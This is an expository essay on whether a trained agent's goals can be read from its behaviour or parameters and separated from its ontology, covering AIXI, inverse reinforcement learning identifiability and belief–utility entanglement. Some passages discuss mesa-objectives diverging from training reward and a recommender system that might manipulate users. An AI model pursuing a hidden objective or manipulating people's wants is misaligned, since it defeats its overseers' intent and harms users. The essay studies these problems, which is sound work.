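# Reading an agent's goals from its trained parameters, and whether those goals can be stated apart from its learned ontology

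## Agents, utility functions, trained parameters and ontologies

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. Chess programs and office-cleaning robots are examples. People describe agents by their goals, and if a programmer has written the goal into the code, anyone who can read the code can check the description. Most of today's capable systems have no goal written in their code. An automatic training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system performs well, and none of those numbers is labeled as a goal. It is therefore unclear how to find out what a trained agent is pursuing, or whether anyone could state its goals without using the concepts it has learned for describing the world.

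### Policies, rewards and expected utility

Agents are usually formalized using reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the environment's state, and takes an action that affects the next state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a *policy* as a mapping from the history of observations and actions so far, together with a task, to a probability for each available action. A policy therefore covers every situation the agent could be in, including those it will never meet. A *reward function* gives a score to each pair of state and action. Zhu notes that a robot's score might draw on task success, time taken, energy used or safety, and that designing it is an engineering problem in its own right. Learning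 means searching for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards.

A *utility function* comes from the theory of rational choice. It gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher expected numbers. In expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, a second function supplies the probabilities, and a rational agent takes the action *a* for which this sum over outcomes *x* is largest:

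$$EU(a)=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,u(x)$$

Suppose a cleaning robot assigns a utility of 10 to a clean floor, 0 to a dirty floor and −40 to a broken vase. Working fast gives a 90% chance of a clean floor and a 10% chance of a broken vase, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Working slowly gives a 70% chance of a clean floor and a 30% chance of a dirty one, for an expected utility of 7, so the robot works slowly. Philosophers dispute whether all rational preferences fit this scheme, partly because of risk aversion and goods that are hard to compare, and a real agent may fit it badly.

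Reward and utility are both numbers, but the reward function used to train a system may differ from the utility function that describes its goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) quotes Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which encourages treating the two as the same by holding that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. If true, the hypothesis guarantees only that some reward function expresses any given goal. It does not follow that developers trained a particular system with the reward function that expresses its goal.

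An agent pursues a *terminal* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a means to another goal. The two can lead to the same behavior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose terminal goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In an ordinary room the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well, but only as a means of collecting dust. If it later finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil.

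### World models and ontologies

An agent that chooses by expected utility has to predict what its actions will cause. Its *world model* is the part of its computation that makes these predictions. The term is currently used loosely, and Zhu finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that its world model uses to describe the world. One cleaning robot might represent a room as floors, furniture and dirt, and another as a grid of small cells with colours and textures. Both robots could predict the effects of their actions well enough to clean the room.

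Developers need not build a world model in for a system to have one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for agents that can pursue many different goals on request. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice among such sequences, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Their algorithm puts either-or goals to the agent, built from two incompatible sub-goals. Because the agent is competent, its choice carries information about which of the two is likelier to succeed. From enough such choices the algorithm estimates the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

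$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues show that even an optimal policy yields no useful bound if the agent aims only at the next step. Their proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

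Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older lines of work. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives the world model from a policy and its goals. Because the experimenter supplies the goals, the theorem concerns the agent's predictions and does not cover an agent whose goal is still unknown to the observer.

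### A goal in its own slot

The cleanest example of a written goal is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

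The last sum is the world model. It runs over every computer program *q* that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly a given sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r* (*U* is the universal computer that runs the programs). A program of length ℓ(*q*) has weight 2^−ℓ(*q*), so short programs count for more, and a program that contradicts the agent's past experience is excluded. The square bracket is the goal, the total reward from the present step *k* to the last step *m*. The alternating maxima and sums on the left represent planning. At each step up to *m*, the maximum selects the best action and the sum averages over what the environment might return.

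No computer can evaluate this expression exactly, but Hutter reports that a scaled-down approximation learned to play Pac-Man without knowing the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the ideal agent as optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

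For the study of goals, the important feature is that utility is specified separately from beliefs. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes a general agent as Π(ρ, *u*, *w*, *A*, *O*), where ρ represents beliefs, *u* utility, *w* the discount on future utility, *A* the possible actions and *O* the possible observations. In AIXI, ρ is the preference for short programs and *u* is the reward. A designer could replace *u* and leave the beliefs alone. Wyeth and Hutter work out how to do this, partly because "we may desire a modular and user-specifiable utility function" when trying to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They also found that some of the programs in AIXI's world model stop making predictions after finitely many steps, so a utility function over whole histories needs a rule for histories that break off. The rule differs according to whether the break represents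 the agent's death or ignorance about what comes next.

AIXI's original goal is easier to define because it refers only to the reward signal, which every program *q* must output however it models the world. "Any ontology is implicit in these programs," Hutter writes. One program might simulate particles and another might follow rules about furniture, but the sum of rewards can be computed from either one's output. A goal about furniture could not be evaluated this way for every program.

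### A goal left to training

A neural network has no separately written utility function. It consists of many layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to the next layer. The intermediate results, called *activations*, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. During training, developers specify a score, such as a reward, and an algorithm (usually some form of gradient descent) adjusts all the weights together, in many small steps, in directions that improve the score. If the trained network pursues a goal, that goal depends on the same weights that produce its perception, predictions and habits.

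The score does not thereby become the goal. Hubinger and colleagues express the relation in two lines, for a network that itself searches for plans that do well by some internal objective:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big),\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big)$$

Training searches for weights θ whose policy π scores well on the *base objective*, such as the reward. The network arrives at that policy by pursuing its own objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the *mesa-objective*. This description is idealised, since it assumes that the network finds the best policy for its objective. The score depends only on the policy, so two networks with different internal objectives but the same behaviour in training get the same score, and the procedure does not favour either on account of its objective.

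Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button and a lamp. Pressing the button always turns on the lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises light will both press as often as they can. A careful observer could work out from the ten-second delay that the reward comes from the lamp. Training selects agents by their behaviour, so it cannot use that clue to choose between them.

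The general point is a difference between what a process has optimised a system for and what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap owes its shape to a designer's search for something that holds water in, but the cap searches for nothing. Evolution selected humans for replication; humans have goals, and those goals only partly overlap with replication. Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, asks which of these cases a trained network resembles, if either, and gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the exit of a maze. In training, every exit door is red. The developers then freeze the policy and put the agent in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It might still head for the door. It might blunder about. Or it might go competently to the red objects, in which case it would be natural to say that it had been after red things all along, although the reward had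 always been for reaching doors. ("Utility" in the title is a loose word for whatever a system pursues, and Mikulik does not claim that trained agents maximise expected utility.)

Mikulik also argues from the mechanics of training that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, and that the most one can hope for is that the policy contains an accurate representation of it. The policy picks each action without the reward signal, which the learning algorithm standardly uses only between actions, to adjust the policy. The conclusion, as worded, is a little too strong. People pursue things they have no direct access to, such as a good name after their death, and a network could likewise represent its reward and pursue it. But that representation would first have to form, and a high score in training does not guarantee that it has.

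In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denies that reward is a kind of utility function. Utility expresses how good an outcome is, whereas reward, on Turner's account, changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. If a robot gets reward for putting away trash while its network is processing information about trash, training strengthens the computations that deal with trash. Those computations need not involve reward. Turner grants that when a system is trained on a broad range of tasks, reward is common to all of them, so computations about reward might gain strength from every task while the others gain it only from their own. Turner also accepts that AIXI is an explicit reward maximiser, because its formula makes it one. A note from 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without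 a built-in world model. Turner had not analysed language models that go through reinforcement learning after their initial training on text. The argument therefore shows that a system trained on reward does not necessarily pursue reward. Some trained systems may still do so, and one has to examine each system to find out.

### Three meanings of "separately"

Can an observer recover such an agent's utility function from its behaviour, its weights or the instructions people give it? If the agent is a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field, could anyone state its goals separately from its learned ontology, and could those goals stay fixed while the ontology changes? "Separately" can mean three things here, and it is easy to mistake an argument for one for an argument for another.

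Separating goals from ontology can mean *free combination*, in which any goal could go with any world model. Two agents might then agree on every prediction and still prefer different outcomes. Hibbard's notation has this form, since it writes *u* and ρ separately. The claim is closely related to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently.

It can also mean *outside statement*, where someone could write the goal down without using the agent's own concepts. Hibbard faced this requirement when he tried to make utility depend on the agent's learned model of its environment. An agent whose utility depends on its raw observations instead may do best by tampering with its own senses. But a designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned any model. Hibbard therefore proposes specifications, in the form of text, images, tables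 or almost anything else, which the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. If they match nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. The utility function is a separate component in this design, but the designer may still be unable to say in advance which structures it will refer to.

In the remaining sense, *stability*, the goal stays the same while the concepts change. Ordinary learning does not change a goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. When it learns that this is false, it stops cleaning, but only its belief has changed. An *ontology change* replaces the concepts in which the goal is stated. Suppose a "diamond maximizer", an agent that is to bring about as much diamond as possible, has a world model that treats carbon atoms as basic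 objects. It then replaces that model with nuclear physics, which has protons and neutrons but no basic object called carbon. The old utility function needs a count of objects that the new model does not list. The agent now needs a rule for which arrangements of the new objects count as diamond, and the old function does not contain one because it was written for the old objects.

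## Why behaviour fits many different goals

An agent's behaviour is the most accessible evidence about its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning methods search for a reward function that would explain this behaviour. Researchers have mostly used them to learn what people want, but the methods also apply to trained networks.

An agent's goal would remain uncertain even to an observer who had its complete policy and an exact description of the environment. Real observers see only a sample of what an agent does, but this one could predict every action in every situation and would learn nothing more by watching. Several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. An agent that pursues one goal badly can also behave exactly like an agent that pursues another goal well, and unusual beliefs can produce the same behaviour as unusual values.

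### Different rewards, same best policy

Even when an observer knows that an agent is perfectly rational, meaning that no other policy collects a higher expected sum of rewards, a trivial reward function always fits its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published one of the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, noted that if the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, so the observed policy is among the best.

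The methods therefore need a rule for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell's algorithm chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a rule that has mostly replaced this one. They assumed that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning that it can take any action, but the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. Both rules pick out one reward function, but they don't show that the agent is pursuing it.

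Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward does not change the agent's preferences, and neither does adding the same constant to the reward at every step, if the agent cannot change the number of steps. *Potential shaping* is more troublesome. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 for developers who wanted to speed up training by rewarding an agent for intermediate progress. They recount a case in which such a bonus backfired. A program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for approaching its destination and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

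Their safe alternative assigns a number Φ(*s*), the *potential*, to every state *s*. The new reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

$$R'(s,s') = R(s,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. Take a corridor of three rooms, A, B and C, with γ = 0.9. The original reward is 10 for entering C, which ends the task, and 0 for everything else. Let Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0. The rewards then change as follows:

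| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| B to C | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

The best policy is still to walk straight to room C, even though anyone who read only the shaped rewards would conclude that the agent is after room B and does not care about C. Starting from A, that route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped one. An agent that goes to B, returns to A and only then walks to C gets 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 under the original reward and 9 − 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 9 + 0 = 7.29 under the shaped one. Circling through B adds nothing to the return, because leaving B subtracts the potential the agent gained by entering it.

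The same cancellation occurs in general. Along any path, the potential the agent gains on entering a state is what it loses, after discounting, on the next step, so only −Φ of the starting state remains. Since the agent cannot choose where it starts, every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their ranking does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a bonus on moves lacks this form, it changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward.

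Changing the environment can help an observer separate the two reward functions only if the observer already knows what the agent's reward depends on. Suppose that someone rewires the building so that stepping right in A leaves the agent in A, and stepping left in A leads to B. If rewards belong to moves between rooms, the shaped reward still gives 9 for entering B from A, the potentials cancel as before, and both reward functions still lead to the same behaviour. If rewards belong to actions, the shaped reward gives 9 for stepping right in A, whatever happens next. An agent with that reward would keep stepping right in A for ever, for a total discounted reward of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, while an agent with the original reward would step left into B and then right into C.

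For rewards that belong to states and actions, mathematicians have worked out how much a set of tests can fix. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch did so in 2021 for noisily rational agents. Such an agent takes action *a* in state *s* with a probability π(*a*|*s*) that the observer knows, and its reward must satisfy

$$R(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

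The function *V* gives the value that the agent expects from each state onwards. Behaviour in a single environment does not constrain *V*, because any choice of *V* yields a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, the observer has 40 equations for 50 unknowns (40 rewards and 10 values). A second environment with the same rewards adds 40 equations but only 10 unknowns. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough, or if the observer sees the agent act under two different discount factors.

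An agent that always takes the best action reveals less, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh found in 2016 that an observer who sees the best policies for all possible environment dynamics can still identify the reward function, except for an added constant and a positive scale factor, which don't affect which policies are best. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues compared how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under different kinds of evidence, including demonstrations and people's comparisons between two courses of action, and whether that ambiguity matters for a given use. A reward function that is good enough for training a new agent in the same environment may be wrong for training one in a different environment.

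### What the agent wants and how well it pursues it

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Nobody knows how people do this. Human mistakes are also systematic. If someone repeatedly makes the same poor choice, an algorithm that treats mistakes as random noise will tend to infer wrongly that the person wants the result.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore treated the link between reward and action as a second unknown. They call it the *planner*, a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy. The planner contains the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = π.

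Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, and they call the proof trivial. Pick any reward function *R*, and define *p* as the planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = π. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. It barely restricts the planner either, since any planner that can produce π for some reward function is a candidate.

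New environments do not help when the agent's planner is unknown. Rewiring the building in the corridor example separated the two reward functions because the observer assumed that the agent would do what its reward function favoured. Without that assumption, the observer can attribute any behaviour in the rewired building to the planner, and so cannot rule out either reward function.

A machine that is supposed to help a person can serve them badly if it doesn't know their reward function. The *regret* of a course of action is the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total it brings. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Since the person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function,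 the machine cannot rule out that this one is theirs.

#### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores its input seems contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann make the rule exact by measuring simplicity as *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy and are nearly as simple as any pair can be.

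Consider a woman who says that she wants to stop smoking and lights a cigarette every morning. The ordinary explanation is that she wants to stop and that craving gets in the way. The three absurd ones are:

- She wants nothing. Her planner returns her actual behaviour for any reward function, and her reward is zero everywhere. In symbols, this is (*p*<sub>π</sub>, 0).
- She wants exactly what she does. Her reward *R*<sub>π</sub> is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and her planner is greedy, meaning that it takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. This is (*p*<sub>g</sub>, *R*<sub>π</sub>).
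- She detests everything she does. Her reward is −1 for each action that she takes and 0 for the rest, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. This is (−*p*<sub>g</sub>, −*R*<sub>π</sub>).

The argument that these pairs are simple has two steps. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy, since a program only has to apply *p* to *R*. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, a few lines of code turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. To build the first, for example, one writes a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and adds a zero. It follows that for every compatible pair (*p*, *R*),

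$$K(p_\pi,0)\;\le\;K(p,R)+c$$

where *K* is complexity and *c* is the length of those few lines. The other two absurd pairs satisfy the same inequality. The constant depends on the programming language, and someone could design a perverse language in which the right answer has the one-character name "0" and everything else takes pages. The theorem covers languages that can express basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, in short programs.

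Another pair is more worrying because its structure is not absurd. If (*p*, *R*) is the reasonable explanation, whatever it is, this pair is (−*p*, −*R*). The reward function −*R* is *R* with the sign of every number reversed, and the planner −*p* reverses the sign of its input before doing what *p* does. The two reversals cancel, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same policy π. The complexity of the two pairs differs by no more than the length of the description of the two reversals. A machine that chose the reversed pair would predict the woman's behaviour perfectly while working against her in everything.

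Armstrong and Mindermann consider several repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the absurd pairs. The planner that ignores its input runs about as fast as the policy, and the other two pairs also remain possible under a small extra assumption. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the zero reward, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy planner. Requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex does not work either, because an observer could divide the possible situations into two groups, explain one group with the first absurd pair and the other with the second, and so shift complexity freely between planner and reward.

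So far this shows that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest. Occam's razor would mislead an observer only if the reasonable pair were also more complex than these, which is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. A reasonable pair has to specify how far each of a person's actions falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of this effect for each product, and similar details for hundreds of other biases. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in experiments on choice have changed their minds about which answer was rational.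 Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, and none has found one.

#### A defence of Occam's razor

A good reply to this conjecture is that the absurd pairs contain the policy, so a program that outputs them has to generate the policy somehow. Perhaps the shortest way to generate a person's policy is to write down what the person wants and how the person plans, then apply the planning method to the wants. If so, the program for each absurd pair would contain the reasonable pair plus some extra code. It would therefore be slightly longer, and an observer who went through the programs from shortest to longest would find the reasonable pair first. This is consistent with the inequality above, which puts the absurd pairs within *c* of the minimum but doesn't imply that any of them is the minimum.

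The informal arguments do not exclude it either. A reasonable pair must be very complex, which is unsurprising because a person's behaviour comes from a brain with billions of cells. But the relevant comparison is with the shortest way of producing that behaviour, which may be just as complex.

The reply also extends to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, and this pair has absurd rivals too, such as a "law" that prints out the whole history whatever the initial conditions were. Given the history, such a law takes only a few lines to write, so it too lies within a small constant of the simplest explanation. Few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics, so if the argument about preferences implies that it is, something must be wrong with the argument.

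Defenders of the conjecture can answer that the reasonable pair yields both the person's policy and an account of the person's mistakes. A description that yields both has to be longer than one that yields only the policy, unless the account of mistakes is easy to compute from the policy, and nobody has found a short method for doing that. Excluding the three absurd pairs by name would not help much, because others nearly as absurd would take their place. An observer who excluded those too would more or less have written the reasonable pair by hand.

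The comparison with compressed files assumes part of what is in dispute. If the shortest program for the policy works by applying the reasonable planner to the reasonable reward, it already contains the information about mistakes. Whether it works that way is an empirical question about human brains, which the mathematics does not answer. A brain might instead contain a dozen interacting parts, none of which is clearly a planner or a reward. Even with the shortest program, someone would then have to decide which parts to count as the person's wants and which as obstacles to them.

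The reply works less well against the reversed pair than against the absurd pairs. A strict rule of choosing the shortest program might still select (*p*, *R*) over (−*p*, −*R*), since the reversals add a few symbols. But a difference that small can favour the other pair in another programming language. If the language's basic operation is to minimise costs, an agent that maximises a reward needs the extra symbols. Physics has similar pairs, such as a theory and the same theory with two minus signs that cancel. These are harmless because both versions give the same answers to every question a physicist asks. An observer who knows the complete policy likewise gets the same predictions from both pairs, even about situations that never occur. But the observer also wants to know which outcomes would be good for the person, and the pairs give opposite answers to that question.

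#### What observers have to assume

In practice people judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and compare the situation to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. In terms of probability, an observer who wants to know how well a reward function *R* explains a policy π has to average over planners:

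$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

The last factor is the probability of each planner before any behaviour comes in. The behaviour cannot supply it.

Working algorithms fill this gap by assuming something about the planner, usually that it is noisily rational. Owain Evans and colleagues instead allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. More accurate assumptions give better results, so Armstrong and Mindermann can accept that these methods do well on many well-defined problems while denying that they could ever establish what a person wants from behaviour alone.

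They also describe a case where the choice matters a great deal. A recommendation system shows people manipulative advertisements, people buy the products, and the system infers that they like the products. Two explanations fit all of the buyers' behaviour. The buyers may be fully rational, with a reward function that favours these products once they have seen the advertisement. Or they may want the same things as before, and the advertisement has made them act against those wants. If the system gives even a small probability to the first explanation, it may be worthwhile for the system to manipulate people, provided it can give them wants that are very easy to satisfy.

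### What the agent wants and what it believes

Even a perfectly rational agent's goals can be ambiguous if the observer does not know its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been playing confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favour her. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by losing, because his confidence makes her think he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, but calling is rational under each, given the belief that goes with it.

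We could settle Alice's case by watching her decide after seeing Bob's cards, because her choice would then show which result she wanted. Her thoughts would show it too, if we could read them, but access to an agent's internals brings its own difficulties. Some other combinations of beliefs and utilities lead to the same choices in every possible situation, so no observation of behaviour could distinguish them.

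Suppose that an agent assigns probability *P*(*w*) to each possible state of the world *w*, and utility *u*(*a*, *w*) to taking action *a* in that state. Choose any positive number *f*(*w*) for each state. Multiply each probability by *f*(*w*), divide each utility by the same number, and rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$P'(w)=\frac{P(w)\,f(w)}{Z},\qquad u'(a,w)=\frac{u(a,w)}{f(w)},\qquad Z=\sum_w P(w)\,f(w)$$

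In each term of the new expected utility, *f*(*w*) cancels:

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,u'(a,w)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,u(a,w)$$

Every action's expected utility has changed by the same factor, 1/*Z*, so the agent makes the same choices. An observer can therefore move part of the description between the agent's beliefs and its utilities, and the policy doesn't determine where to divide them.

The descriptions below are of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. In the first, the person thinks the chance of rain is one in three. The second raises that chance to one half and halves the utility of each outcome in which it rains. The last makes the person nearly certain of rain and divides the first description's utilities for those outcomes by 18.

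| Chance of rain | Action | Utility in rain | Utility when dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Umbrella | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 1/3 | No umbrella | 0 | 5 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | Umbrella | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | No umbrella | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 9/10 | Umbrella | 0.33 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 9/10 | No umbrella | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

In all three descriptions, taking the umbrella has 1.2 times the expected utility of going without it. The person who expects rain but hardly cares about getting wet behaves the same way as the person who thinks rain is unlikely but cares a lot about getting wet.

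Watching the person learn does not distinguish the descriptions either. A forecast of rain that is twice as likely on days when rain is coming as on other days doubles the odds of rain under each description. Under the first, the chance of rain goes from 1/3 to 1/2, and the expected utilities become 4.5 and 2.5. Under the second, it goes from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected utilities become 3 and 1.67. The ratio is 1.8 in both cases, so the forecast still favours the umbrella equally strongly under both descriptions.

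The essay *utility functions and probabilities are entangled* applies the point to charity. Two donors, April and Autumn, switch to funding AI safety research, and both now put its expected value at a billion lives. April has changed her mind about the facts, while Autumn has changed her moral views. Their donations are the same, so nobody could tell from them which donor had adopted new values.

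#### Utilities that depend on the state of the world

The exchange works only if the same thing can be worth different amounts in different states. Halving the utilities in rain means that every outcome counts for half as much to the agent on a rainy day. An observer who could rule this out could measure the agent's beliefs by offering it bets. Suppose the agent can choose between a ticket that pays ten dollars if it rains and one that pays ten dollars if it stays dry, and it takes the first. If ten dollars are worth the same to it in either case, it must think rain more likely than not. But if it needs a taxi when it rains, ten dollars are worth more to it then, and it might take the same ticket even if it thinks rain less likely than not.

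Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gives the classic derivation of probabilities and utilities from preferences. In Savage's theory, an action assigns a consequence to each state, and utility depends only on the consequence. Two of the axioms support this. If an agent prefers one prize to another, it must prefer that prize in every state it considers possible. If it would rather bet on dry weather than on rain for one prize, it must do so for any other prize worth having. Given all the axioms, exactly one probability function fits the agent's preferences when paired with a utility function that doesn't depend on the state.

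The uniqueness depends on that last condition. The axioms restrict preferences, which the exchange between *P* and *u* does not change. An agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms can therefore also be described with different probabilities and with utilities that vary from state to state, but Savage's result sets those descriptions aside.

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued that the probability inferred from an agent's preferences is unique only relative to a choice of which consequences count as constant across states, and that there may be several such choices. In their example, an agent deals in two currencies at an uncertain exchange rate. Suppose, in simple numbers, that a pound will be worth either one dollar or two, and that the agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar in the first case and one that pays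 a dollar in the second. An observer who takes the dollar to have constant value concludes that the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. But the agent also values a ticket for a pound in the second case twice as much as a ticket for a pound in the first, since a pound then buys two dollars. An observer who takes the pound to have constant value therefore concludes that the agent gives the second case a probability of 2/3. Both observers attribute to the agent a utility function that ignores the state, and both can cite Savage's theorem, so which of them is right depends on a convention about what to hold constant.

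Describing consequences in more detail does not avoid the convention. "Staying dry in a downpour" and "carrying an umbrella in the sun" could be two consequences, each with its own utility, so that no utility would need to depend on the state. But Savage's theory needs preferences among all assignments of consequences to states, including one that delivers "staying dry in a downpour" on a cloudless day. Agents never face that choice, so their policies don't include it.

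Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane found a way to fix both probabilities and state-dependent utilities. Their method uses preferences among hypothetical gambles in which a separate random experiment determines the prize and the state of the world. The agent would have to say, for instance, what it would choose if a coin decided whether it rained. A person can answer such a question, but the answer is a statement about an imaginary choice, and an observer who has only the policy has no record of it.

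#### Beliefs and desires as one object

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) replaces the division into states, actions and consequences with propositions, including propositions about what the agent itself will do. The agent gives each proposition *X* a probability *P*(*X*) and a *desirability* *V*(*X*), which expresses how good the agent would find the news that *X* is true. If *X* and *Y* cannot both be true, the desirability of "*X* or *Y*" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities. Ethan Bolker supplied much of the mathematics for this framework.

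The ambiguity returns in a new form. Give the agent a desirability of 0 for the proposition that is true in any case, so that good news is positive and bad news negative. Then replace the two functions by

$$P'(X)=P(X)\Big(1+\tfrac12 V(X)\Big),\qquad V'(X)=\frac{V(X)}{1+\tfrac12 V(X)}$$

Whenever *V*(*X*) is higher than *V*(*Y*), *V′*(*X*) is higher than *V′*(*Y*), so the agent ranks all propositions as it did before. Suppose the agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each, with desirabilities of −1 and +1 respectively. After the change, dry weather has a probability of 3/4 and a desirability of 0.67, while rain has a probability of 1/4 and a desirability of −2. The agent now considers rain less likely and dislikes it more, but its preferences are the same.

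Each proposition can be drawn as an arrow from the origin, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its desirability on the vertical axis. The slope of the arrow is then the proposition's desirability. When two propositions exclude each other, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. The agent's preferences depend only on the order of the slopes, so tilting or stretching the whole diagram leaves them unchanged if it preserves that order and makes no probability negative. The last condition limits the ambiguity. In the formula above, 1 + ½*V*(*X*) has to be positive for every proposition, so the formula fails for an agent that gives any proposition a desirability of −2 or less. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, any such change to the probabilities would make some of them negative, so the preferences determine the probabilities.

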